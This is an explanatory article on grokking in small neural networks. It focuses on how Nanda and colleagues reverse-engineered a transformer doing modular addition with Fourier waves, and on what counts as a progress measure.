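# Progress measures for grokking: using mechanistic interpretability to track training

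## Grokking and the network in which it was studied

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training data early but generalises to unseen data only after much further training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, which studied small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. For most of such a run, the network answers every training question correctly but does little better than chance on unseen questions. Then, over a comparatively short stretch of training, it learns to answer nearly all of them correctly.

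In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, then worked out from its weights how it did the sum. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. They were also interested in a broader problem: neural networks sometimes gain an ability abruptly as they grow or train for longer, and a developer who watches only test scores may get no warning. In a network small enough to understand completely, researchers can check whether the internal change is abrupt too.

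### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimiser runs the network on examples with known answers and nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the network's answers. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Experimenters hold back some examples and score the network on those too, to find out whether it has learned a rule or only memorised the training examples. The held-back examples are called the test set, or the validation set in some papers. A network that does well on its training data and badly on the test set has overfitted.

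For a task with 113 possible answers, the network outputs 113 numbers, called logits, one for each answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer has the highest logit. The cross-entropy loss, usually just called "the loss", is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability on the right answer. The loss is zero if the network always puts a probability of 1 on the right answer. Random guessing, which gives every answer a probability of 1/113, has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. A network that has memorised its training data can have a much higher loss on other questions, because it can put nearly all the probability on wrong answers. If it puts a probability of one in a million on the right answer, the loss is 13.8.

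Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so the logits can shift a good deal, changing the loss, before accuracy changes.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step. A weight then stays large only if the updates that fit the training data keep increasing it. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe this as training the network both to give the correct answer a high probability and to keep its weights small. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage overfitting by favouring simpler networks.

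### The discovery of 2022

Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, worked with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. They chose an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, wrote out its full table of pairs and answers, and trained a small transformer on a random part of the table. The network then had to predict the remaining answers. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so it could learn the order of the numbers only from how they combine.

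Their most dramatic run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps. Validation accuracy showed very little generalisation before step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. The team left weight decay out of this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, though most of their other runs included it.

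By ordinary standards, such a run looks finished and unsuccessful within its first few thousand steps. Engineers usually stop training once the test loss starts to rise. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), grokking was discovered because a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on data outside its training set. The team took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with the thing observed.

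Grokking did not always occur, even on these tables. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves tended to move together. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the points lay roughly on a circle. This hinted at what the successful networks might be doing, but Power and colleagues did not work out how the circle was used in the calculation.

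Since then, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical models such as linear regression. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reported similar delays in a 7-billion-parameter language model, occurring at different times for different groups of data. Grokking is also sensitive to the model and training settings. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that smaller transformers can learn modular arithmetic with no delay, and Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, saw grokking only within a narrow range of weight decay.

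### A one-layer transformer in four stages

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied takes a sequence of three symbols (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. It computes the answer from the symbols in four stages.

The first step is the embedding, which assigns each of the 113 numbers a vector, a list of 128 values. The network looks up the vectors for *a* and *b* and adds to each another vector that marks its position in the input. All these values start out random, and training sets them.

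At this point the vector at the equals sign contains no information about *a* or *b*, so attention has to bring it there. Each of the network's four attention heads takes a weighted average of information from every position in the row and adds it to that vector. The weights are positive and sum to one. In the trained network, the heads place only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight on the equals sign itself, on average, so each head in effect divides its weight between *a* and *b*. Both this division and the information the head moves depend on the two numbers. Attention can therefore multiply one function of the inputs by another, which addition with fixed weights cannot do.

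Next the vector passes through a layer of 512 neurons, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 values and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is called the neuron's activation.

In the last stage, one matrix turns the 512 activations back into 128 values, and another turns those into 113 logits. Since both steps use only multiplication and addition, Nanda and colleagues multiply the two matrices into a single 113 by 512 table, the neuron-logit map. Each entry shows how much one neuron raises or lowers the logit of one answer.

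This description leaves out a connection that carries the vector around the MLP directly to the output. To see whether it mattered, Nanda and colleagues set its contribution to zero. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still negligible. This kind of test, in which the experimenter removes or replaces part of a network's computation to see what depends on it, is called an ablation. When they set the output of the attention heads to zero instead, the loss rose to 24.3, about five times the loss from random guessing.

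### Tables as sums of waves

The analysis of this network relies on one mathematical tool, the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of waves. Take any list of 113 numbers *f*(0), *f*(1), … , *f*(112). There is exactly one way to write it as

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ [ αₖ cos(2π*kx*/113) + βₖ sin(2π*kx*/113) ], with *k* running from 1 to 56.

The frequency *k* is the number of full cycles a wave completes as *x* runs from 0 to 113. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines have 113 coefficients in total, as many as there are numbers in the list, so the transform loses no information and can be reversed. Frequencies above 56 would add nothing, because a cosine of frequency 113 − *k* takes the same values at whole numbers as a cosine of frequency *k*. For example, on a list of three numbers, 1 + 2 cos(2π*x*/3) gives 3, 0, 0 at *x* = 0, 1 and 2.

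The transform is useful here because it reveals regular rhythms in a list of numbers. Describing a list of random numbers generally takes all 113 coefficients, but a list with a regular rhythm may need only two or three, with the rest at or near zero. Such a list is called sparse in the Fourier basis. If a trained network's weights look like noise but become sparse after the transform, training has organised them around a few waves.

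The method extends to tables with two inputs. A single neuron's activations over all possible input pairs fill a table of 113 rows and 113 columns. The table's building blocks are 12,769 products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, counting the constant as a wave, which is as many as the table has cells. These waves suit clock arithmetic particularly well because each repeats exactly every 113 steps. A wave has the same value at 118 as at 5, so wrapping around needs no separate step. The trained network adds its two numbers using waves of just five frequencies.

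### The 2023 experiment

The task was addition modulo 113. Given *a* and *b* between 0 and 112, the network had to output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830. Because there are so few pairs, they could test it on all the others instead of a sample.

| Part of the set-up | Value |
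|---|---|
| Task | (*a* + *b*) mod 113 |
| Training data | 30% of 12,769 pairs |
| Network | one-layer transformer, width 128 |
| Attention | 4 heads of dimension 32 |
| MLP | 512 ReLU neurons |
| LayerNorm | none |
| Optimiser | AdamW, full batch |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 1 |
| Length of training | 40,000 epochs |

The network has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step that most transformers include, so its arithmetic is easier to follow. It uses separate weights for the embedding and the final map to logits, whereas some transformers use one set for both. Based on the dimensions in the table, it has a little over 200,000 weights, which is more than enough to store fewer than 4,000 answers.

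AdamW is a widely used optimiser, and the learning rate sets the size of its steps. "Full batch" means that every step uses all the training pairs, so one epoch is one step. AdamW multiplies the weight decay of 1 by the learning rate, so each step shrinks every weight by 0.1%. This has a strong effect over a run of this length, since a weight that training did not otherwise change would halve in about 700 epochs.

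Nanda and colleagues trained five networks in this way from different random starting points, and all five grokked. Training accuracy soon reached 100% and training loss dropped quickly, while test accuracy stayed low and test loss stayed high. Test accuracy then rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000, though the exact timing varied between runs. The network they later analysed in detail finished with a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means it gave wrong answers a total probability of about one in four million on average.

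575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of checkpoints (saved copies of a network at successive moments of training), includes an independent run with nearly the same set-up that gives a more exact measure of the delay. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, but test accuracy didn't pass 90% until epoch 10,017, after about 74 times as many epochs. 575-lab put the whole run at about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the experiment is quick to repeat.

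For thousands of epochs before the jump, accuracy gives almost no sign that anything is happening. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022, according to Nanda and colleagues, that training might wander at random among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. In that case, there would be no steady progress to observe. Alternatively, the network might build the general solution piece by piece without a matching rise in test accuracy. Both accounts predict much the same accuracy curves, so Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations to find what changes inside the network while the curves are flat.

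## What a progress measure is

The idea of measuring hidden progress comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a simpler task than modular addition. The networks' loss stays flat for most of training and then falls quickly. The researchers found that training progresses steadily even while the loss is flat, and they used the term "progress measure" for quantities that reveal this.

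### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Their task, sparse parity, takes a row of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of *k* of them. The *k* positions are the same in every example, but the network has to learn which they are. For example, if *n* = 5, *k* = 2 and the relevant positions are 1 and 2, the answer for the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1) is −1, and flipping the sign of any of the last three numbers doesn't change it.

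The task is hard because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who knew that position 1 mattered but wrongly paired it with position 3 would be right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and all but one have zero correlation with the answer.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, usually with fresh random examples at every step, so memorising them didn't help. In almost all the networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped fast. When they instead reused a small fixed set of examples, with some weight decay, the networks grokked.

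The obvious explanation for the plateau is blind search, much like the random wandering that Millidge proposed for grokking. Several observations count against it:

- Randomly chosen weights come close to a correct solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, so a blind search should take exponentially long. On small tasks, the actual training time grew only as a power of *n*, with an exponent roughly proportional to *k*.
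- A blind search sometimes succeeds almost at once. In a million runs, none did.
- Runs that began from the same weights but saw different random examples finished at similar times, so luck along the way mattered little.
- If each neuron were conducting its own search, a network with ten times as many neurons should finish about ten times sooner. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons brought no further gain.

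To find out what happens instead, the team looked at the gradient, the list of numbers that tells the optimiser which way to move each weight and how strongly. Consider a single ReLU neuron that starts with all its weights at 1. Under a simple loss that rewards agreement with the right answer *y*, the average push on weight *i* is

E[ *y* · *x*ᵢ · **1**(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ 0) ],

where E is the average over all inputs and **1**(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since *x*ᵢ is +1 or −1, its square is 1. Multiplying *y* by *x*ᵢ therefore removes *x*ᵢ from the product if position *i* is relevant, and adds it to the product if not. In the five-number example, the push on a relevant weight depends on a single input, while the push on an irrelevant weight depends on a product of three. Whether the inputs sum to a positive number is more strongly correlated with one input than with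 a product of three, so the pushes differ: 3/16 for positions 1 and 2, and −1/16 for the others. A single neuron of this kind cannot compute the product, but its first update already separates the relevant positions from the irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because products of ±1 inputs play the same role for such functions as waves play for lists of numbers. The gap is small when *n* is large, of order *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and the randomness of the examples hides it at any one step, but it accumulates over many steps. They proved that a two-layer network can learn parities in this way, given particular starting weights and very large batches of examples. For a more idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of training. The experiments succeeded under much broader conditions than the proofs cover, even with one example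 per step.

They plotted the loss alongside the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. Random jitter alone would make this distance grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, whereas a constant push would make it grow in proportion to the number of steps. During the plateau, the growth clearly differed from what jitter would produce. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. One family of very wide networks trained on large batches had no plateau, and its error curve showed the same gradual learning from the start.

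Barak and colleagues define a progress measure broadly, as any function of the current state of training that helps predict how much time remains until success. In a memoryless search, the current weights don't help predict the time remaining, so no progress measure can exist. Finding one therefore rules out memoryless search. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out much else. For example, if a program checks every possible set of positions in a fixed order, the number of steps so far is a progress measure. Their case for the gradual mechanism is based on the analysis of the gradient.

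### Smoother, earlier and causally linked

Nanda and colleagues adopted the term and made it stricter. In their introduction, they require a progress measure to change more smoothly than performance, move before the sudden change in performance, and be causally linked to that change. Elsewhere in the paper they use the term more loosely, once leaving out the causal link and once describing progress measures simply as metrics that track a network's progress during training. The strict version is more useful because each of its conditions rules out some metrics.

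A progress measure has to change more smoothly than performance does. A quantity that jumps as suddenly as accuracy, at the same point in training, doesn't help explain the jump. Nanda and colleagues set no numerical threshold for smoothness, so in practice a researcher judges it by looking at the two curves.

The timing condition requires the measure to move while performance is still flat. The movement does not have to indicate when performance will jump, and Nanda and colleagues write that their measures cannot be used to predict this.

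The causal link is by far the hardest condition to establish, because many quantities change steadily during training and most have nothing to do with the jump. The best evidence comes from speeding up, holding back or removing whatever the measure tracks during training, and checking whether the jump moves. Ablating a component of the finished network is weaker evidence, because it can show that the network now depends on that component but not that the component's growth produced the jump.

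### Two later definitions

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) formally define a progress measure in *Beyond Progress Measures*. Let *f* be a function that takes a network's weights and the number of training steps and returns a single number. Then *f* is a progress measure of some phenomenon if a second function, such as a simple threshold, can convert its value into 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it does not.

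This definition sets no condition on smoothness, timing or cause. Even test accuracy counts as a progress measure for its own jump, for example with a threshold at 90%. Gu and colleagues propose measuring the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, such as 5 and 6. In networks trained on four different moduli, from 47 to 379, this distance moved almost exactly in step with the test loss. They count this as a merit, and it is convenient because the measure takes little compute and needs no test data. By the standard of Nanda and colleagues it is a drawback, because a measure that moves with the test loss gives no earlier sign of progress. The distance also stopped tracking test performance in networks with more layers, where it kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down.

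*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a third definition. A progress measure is a single number, computed from a network's internals, that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore track the mechanism before the behaviour it supports changes. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they require the measure to track a particular mechanism. The causal link is only implied, by the word "supports". They add that most progress measures are retrospective, because researchers usually work out the finished mechanism before computing the measure on earlier checkpoints.

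### Four hard cases

A counter of training steps rises smoothly from the start of training, long before any jump. For a single run, it also satisfies the definition of Gu and colleagues, because a threshold near epoch 10,000 separates the time before the jump from the time after it. But it fails the causal condition, because adding 5,000 to the counter without any training would not change the network, and the counter rises just as fast in a run that never generalises.

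The total size of the weights is a more serious candidate. In the modular addition network, the sum of squared weights falls gradually during the plateau and then more steeply around the time of the jump, so it does reasonably well on smoothness and timing. It may also play a causal role, since Barez and colleagues note that experimenters can induce or remove grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. But a small total does not make a network accurate, because a network with every weight at zero has the smallest possible total and gives each of the 113 answers the same probability.

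Gu and colleagues kept most rows of the addition table modulo 97 out of the training set and left weight decay at its usual strength. Test accuracy never reached 8%. Pressure towards small weights is evidently not enough to make a network generalize, and the total size of the weights can fall alongside many different internal changes. Total size therefore fails the causal condition in the sense that it does not isolate the change that produces correct answers.

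Test loss often changes more smoothly than test accuracy, but in grokking it fails on timing as a measure of progress towards high accuracy, because it stays high through the plateau and drops only when accuracy jumps. It also fails the causal condition, in grokking and in every other setting. Loss and accuracy are both computed from the same logits, so a change in one cannot cause a change in the other.

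The simplest case is a detector that reads 0 until test accuracy passes 90% and 1 afterward. Its change is as abrupt as the jump in accuracy, comes no earlier, and does not help cause the jump, so the detector fails all three conditions. It still fully meets Gu and colleagues' definition, which seems a good reason to treat that definition as a description of detectors in general and keep the stricter one for progress measures.

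### Whether the jump is real

Choosing a smoother score sometimes makes a jump disappear, so there may never have been anything to explain. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly.

Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. A steady rise in *p* then looks like a sudden rise in accuracy, while the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − *p*), falls steadily.

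| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that digits are not independent, but the pattern matched what they found in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), the improvement was smooth. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, did better than chance.

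They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed there appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. The team also deliberately made image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting only images reconstructed to within a fixed error.

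Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported cases of language models suddenly gaining abilities are products of the scoring, but they don't claim that models never gain abilities suddenly. Their argument does not account for grokking. The modular addition network answers with a single symbol, so it doesn't have to get a string of digits right all at once, and its test loss, which is continuous, also drops abruptly. The argument doesn't account for sparse parities either, where the answer is a single sign and the loss itself is flat.

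Later experiments found that some changes in language models also persist when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text used for training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights all stayed at chance until this loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the right option. However, scores climbed gradually rather than abruptly once the loss had passed the threshold.

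*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), gives better evidence of a real divide. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points at each model size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when the team switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. They found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights, after resetting its last layers in 80 different ways and retraining it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

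The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see a leap even though the probability of success was changing smoothly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the leaps are real for individual networks but need not mark a fixed size at which an ability becomes learnable.

### What a smooth curve leaves out

A continuous metric can show gradual change where another metric shows a sudden jump, but it gives little information about what causes the jump. Nanda and colleagues point out that the loss of language models falls smoothly with size while their scores on particular tests jump, and that the loss does not explain why.

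Part of the trouble is that a loss is an average. A network that answers half of the modular addition questions perfectly and guesses on the rest has an average loss of about 2.36. So does a network that puts a probability of 9.4% on the right answer to every question. The first might have memorised half of the addition table, while the second might have learned a weak version of a general rule, so a smooth decline through 2.36 could come from either.

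Krakauer and colleagues, as summarised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. In their view, researchers would need to identify a mechanism inside the network that is much simpler than the full set of weights and still explains the behaviour. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone who suspects a sudden ability first try a continuous score, then look for an internal measure that moves before the jump. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

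Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures for modular addition. Both separate the part of the logits produced by the general rule from the rest, so they first had to know what rule the network had learned.

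## The algorithm the network learns, and the evidence for it

The trained network represents each number as an angle. It adds the angles for *a* and *b*, then gives each possible answer a higher logit the closer its angle is to the total. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Nanda recalled staring at the weights for a week and a half before working out the algorithm, then spending another week or two refining the account.

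### Adding numbers as angles

Adding on a clock means combining two rotations. On a clock with 113 hours, the number *x* corresponds to *x*/113 of a full turn. Turning by *a* and then by *b* leads to the same place as turning by the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113, because a full turn returns to where it started. This still works if every rotation is *k* times as large, where *k* is a whole number from 1 to 56, called the frequency. The angle for *x* is then *wx*, with *w* = 2π*k*/113.

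The network can't simply add these angles, because it represents each one by two values, its cosine and its sine. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. The algorithm finds the combined angle with identities from school trigonometry:

1. Look up cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for a few frequencies.
2. Multiply these values in pairs to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
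   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).
   This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies to get the logit of *c*.

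(Where Nanda and colleagues first set out the algorithm, the formula for cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) has a misprint, with cos(*wa*) in place of cos(*wb*). The correct version appears later in their paper.)

Most of this is easy for a transformer. The embedding is a table with one row per number, so it only has to store 113 values of each wave, not compute cosines in general. The last two steps are easy too, because the answer *c* is not an input and the neuron-logit map can store cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) as fixed weights. Multiplying cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*) is the hard part, since both change with the input.

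### Why one frequency is not enough

For example, 60 + 90 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, after dropping full turns, the angle for 60 is 156.1° and the angle for 90 is 54.2°. Their sum is 210.3°, the angle for 37. But the angle for 45 is 207.1°, only about 3° away, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

At frequency 35, the angles for 37 and 45 are 172° apart, and 45 scores −0.990. Adding the scores at frequencies 14 and 35 gives 2 for the right answer, 37, and about 0.01 for 45. Other wrong answers are still close. For example, 53 scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35, so a third frequency is needed to separate 53 from 37.

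The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The scores in the table assume that all five count equally, which is only roughly true of the network.

| Answer | Distance from 37 | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
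| 53 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 59 | 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.39 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which are 16 above and 16 below the right answer. The waves all peak together at the right answer, an effect called constructive interference, and partly cancel everywhere else.

The gap matters because softmax turns differences between logits into probabilities. With frequency 14 alone, the highest wrong logit is only 0.0015 below the correct one. To reach the network's final loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network would have to multiply that wave by about 10,000, which requires large weights, and weight decay penalizes them. With five frequencies, multiplying each wave by about 7 is enough.

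### Where the products come from

Attention produces some of the products. Each head in effect divides its weight between *a* and *b*, and Nanda and colleagues found that the share on *a* closely follows the formula

0.5 + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)) + β(sin(*wa*) − sin(*wb*)),

with a single frequency for each head. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance, the variation in the weight from one input pair to another.

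Suppose, for simplicity, that β is zero and that the head moves the cosine of each number. Its output is then

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*))².

Expanding the square gives the product cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which the algorithm needs. Two of the four heads work roughly this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52.

The other two heads both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but the patterns are nearly opposite, so when one head puts more weight on *a*, the other puts more on *b*. The heads move nearly the same information, so their products cancel, leaving the sum of the waves for *a* and *b* at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

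The ReLU neurons therefore compute most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. A neuron that added two waves and squared the result would produce a product, because the square of cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) contains 2 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). A ReLU does something similar, because ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and |*x*|, like *x*², is the same for *x* and −*x*.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this idea on simpler networks that add modulo 23 and have one layer of 512 neurons and no attention. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |*x*|, *x*² or *x*⁴, the network still answered every question correctly. With *x* or *x*³, which change sign when *x* does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing.

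### Rectangles under a curve

This test indicates which part of the ReLU matters, but not how hundreds of neurons together produce a clean cosine. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier work had identified the waves entering and leaving the neuron layer but treated the layer as a black box. They explained the layer for a related network that adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention, with equal weight on *a* and *b*. It uses a variant of the algorithm, called the "pizza" algorithm.

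With fixed attention, the heads can only average the waves for the two numbers, and the average is

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2).

The second factor contains half the angle the algorithm needs, so the neurons must double it. Each neuron mostly responds to one frequency and has its own phase φ, the amount by which its wave is shifted. Apart from the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, its activation is ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)). Yip and colleagues found that the neuron's effect on the logit of answer *c* is also a wave, cos(*wc* + 2φ), whose phase is almost exactly twice the neuron's.

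Each answer's logit adds up these contributions from all the neurons. If the phases are spread round the circle, the sum for one frequency approximates an integral with an exact solution:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in the usual way of estimating the area under a curve. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, and its weights determine how wide it is. When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency.

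They also trained 150 more networks from other random starts. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Those networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the error was below 10% for 295 of them.

The factor that depends on *a* − *b* leaves this kind of network with a weak signal when the angles for *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, because their average is then close to zero. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one, and that this response helps most for exactly those pairs. As a result, the plain formula cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) explains 98% of the variance in the final logits, while the pizza formula, which includes the extra factor, explains 86%. Two networks can therefore produce nearly the same logits in different ways.

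### How the neurons' errors cancel

A single neuron gives a poor answer. He and colleagues worked out exactly how poor for a neuron that squares its input, in a network without attention. If the neuron has phase φ on its input side and 2φ on its output side, its contribution to the logit of *c* is proportional to

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ) ].

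The useful part, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), does not contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron with this frequency. This depends on the output phase being 2φ, which He and colleagues call phase alignment. Otherwise, the useful parts would be shifted by different amounts and would no longer reinforce each other. The two unwanted terms depend on φ, and their positive and negative values cancel across neurons when the phases are spread evenly.

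The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on φ, so the sum doesn't cancel it. He et al. proved that, as a result, a network using every frequency equally still has false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, each half as high as the peak at *a* + *b*. For 60 + 90 on the 113-hour clock, they would be at 7 and 67. These peaks have little effect once the weights are large enough, because softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the highest peak.

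To test how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size. With all 11 frequencies, and with phases spread around the whole circle, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. With four frequencies, the average loss was 0.029, and with only one it was 1.64. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

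### Waves in the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that their network uses the Fourier multiplication algorithm. They first applied the Fourier transform to its weights and activations, and found that the trained embedding had noticeably large components at only six of the 56 frequencies. Five of these, the key frequencies, also appear in later parts of the network. The attention heads and neurons show periodic patterns too. For example, the first neuron's activation repeats at frequency 42.

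The logits are just as sparse. Each answer's table of logits is a sum of 12,769 products of waves, but only 20 are large, four for each key frequency. The task alone would not produce this pattern, because a table with 1 where that answer is right and 0 elsewhere would use all 56 frequencies equally.

Such regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't show whether or how the network uses the waves. For example, later parts of the network make little use of the sixth frequency in the embedding.

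### The map from neurons to answers

The neuron-logit map has 57,856 entries. If the network uses this algorithm, the map's columns should be built from ten waves in *c*, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from these waves, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the original. The map therefore has approximately rank 10.

Each of the ten waves comes with a list of 512 weights, one per neuron, which combines all the activations into a single number. If the algorithm is right, the number paired with cos(*wc*) should be a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and the number paired with sin(*wc*) a multiple of sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). For the cosine at frequency 41, the two largest terms were

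44.8 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 44.8 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

This matches the identity for cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) in both coefficients and sign. For each of the ten combinations, a single term of the expected form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The match is strong evidence because Nanda and colleagues derived the combinations from the output weights, not the activations, and the four products could have appeared in any proportion.

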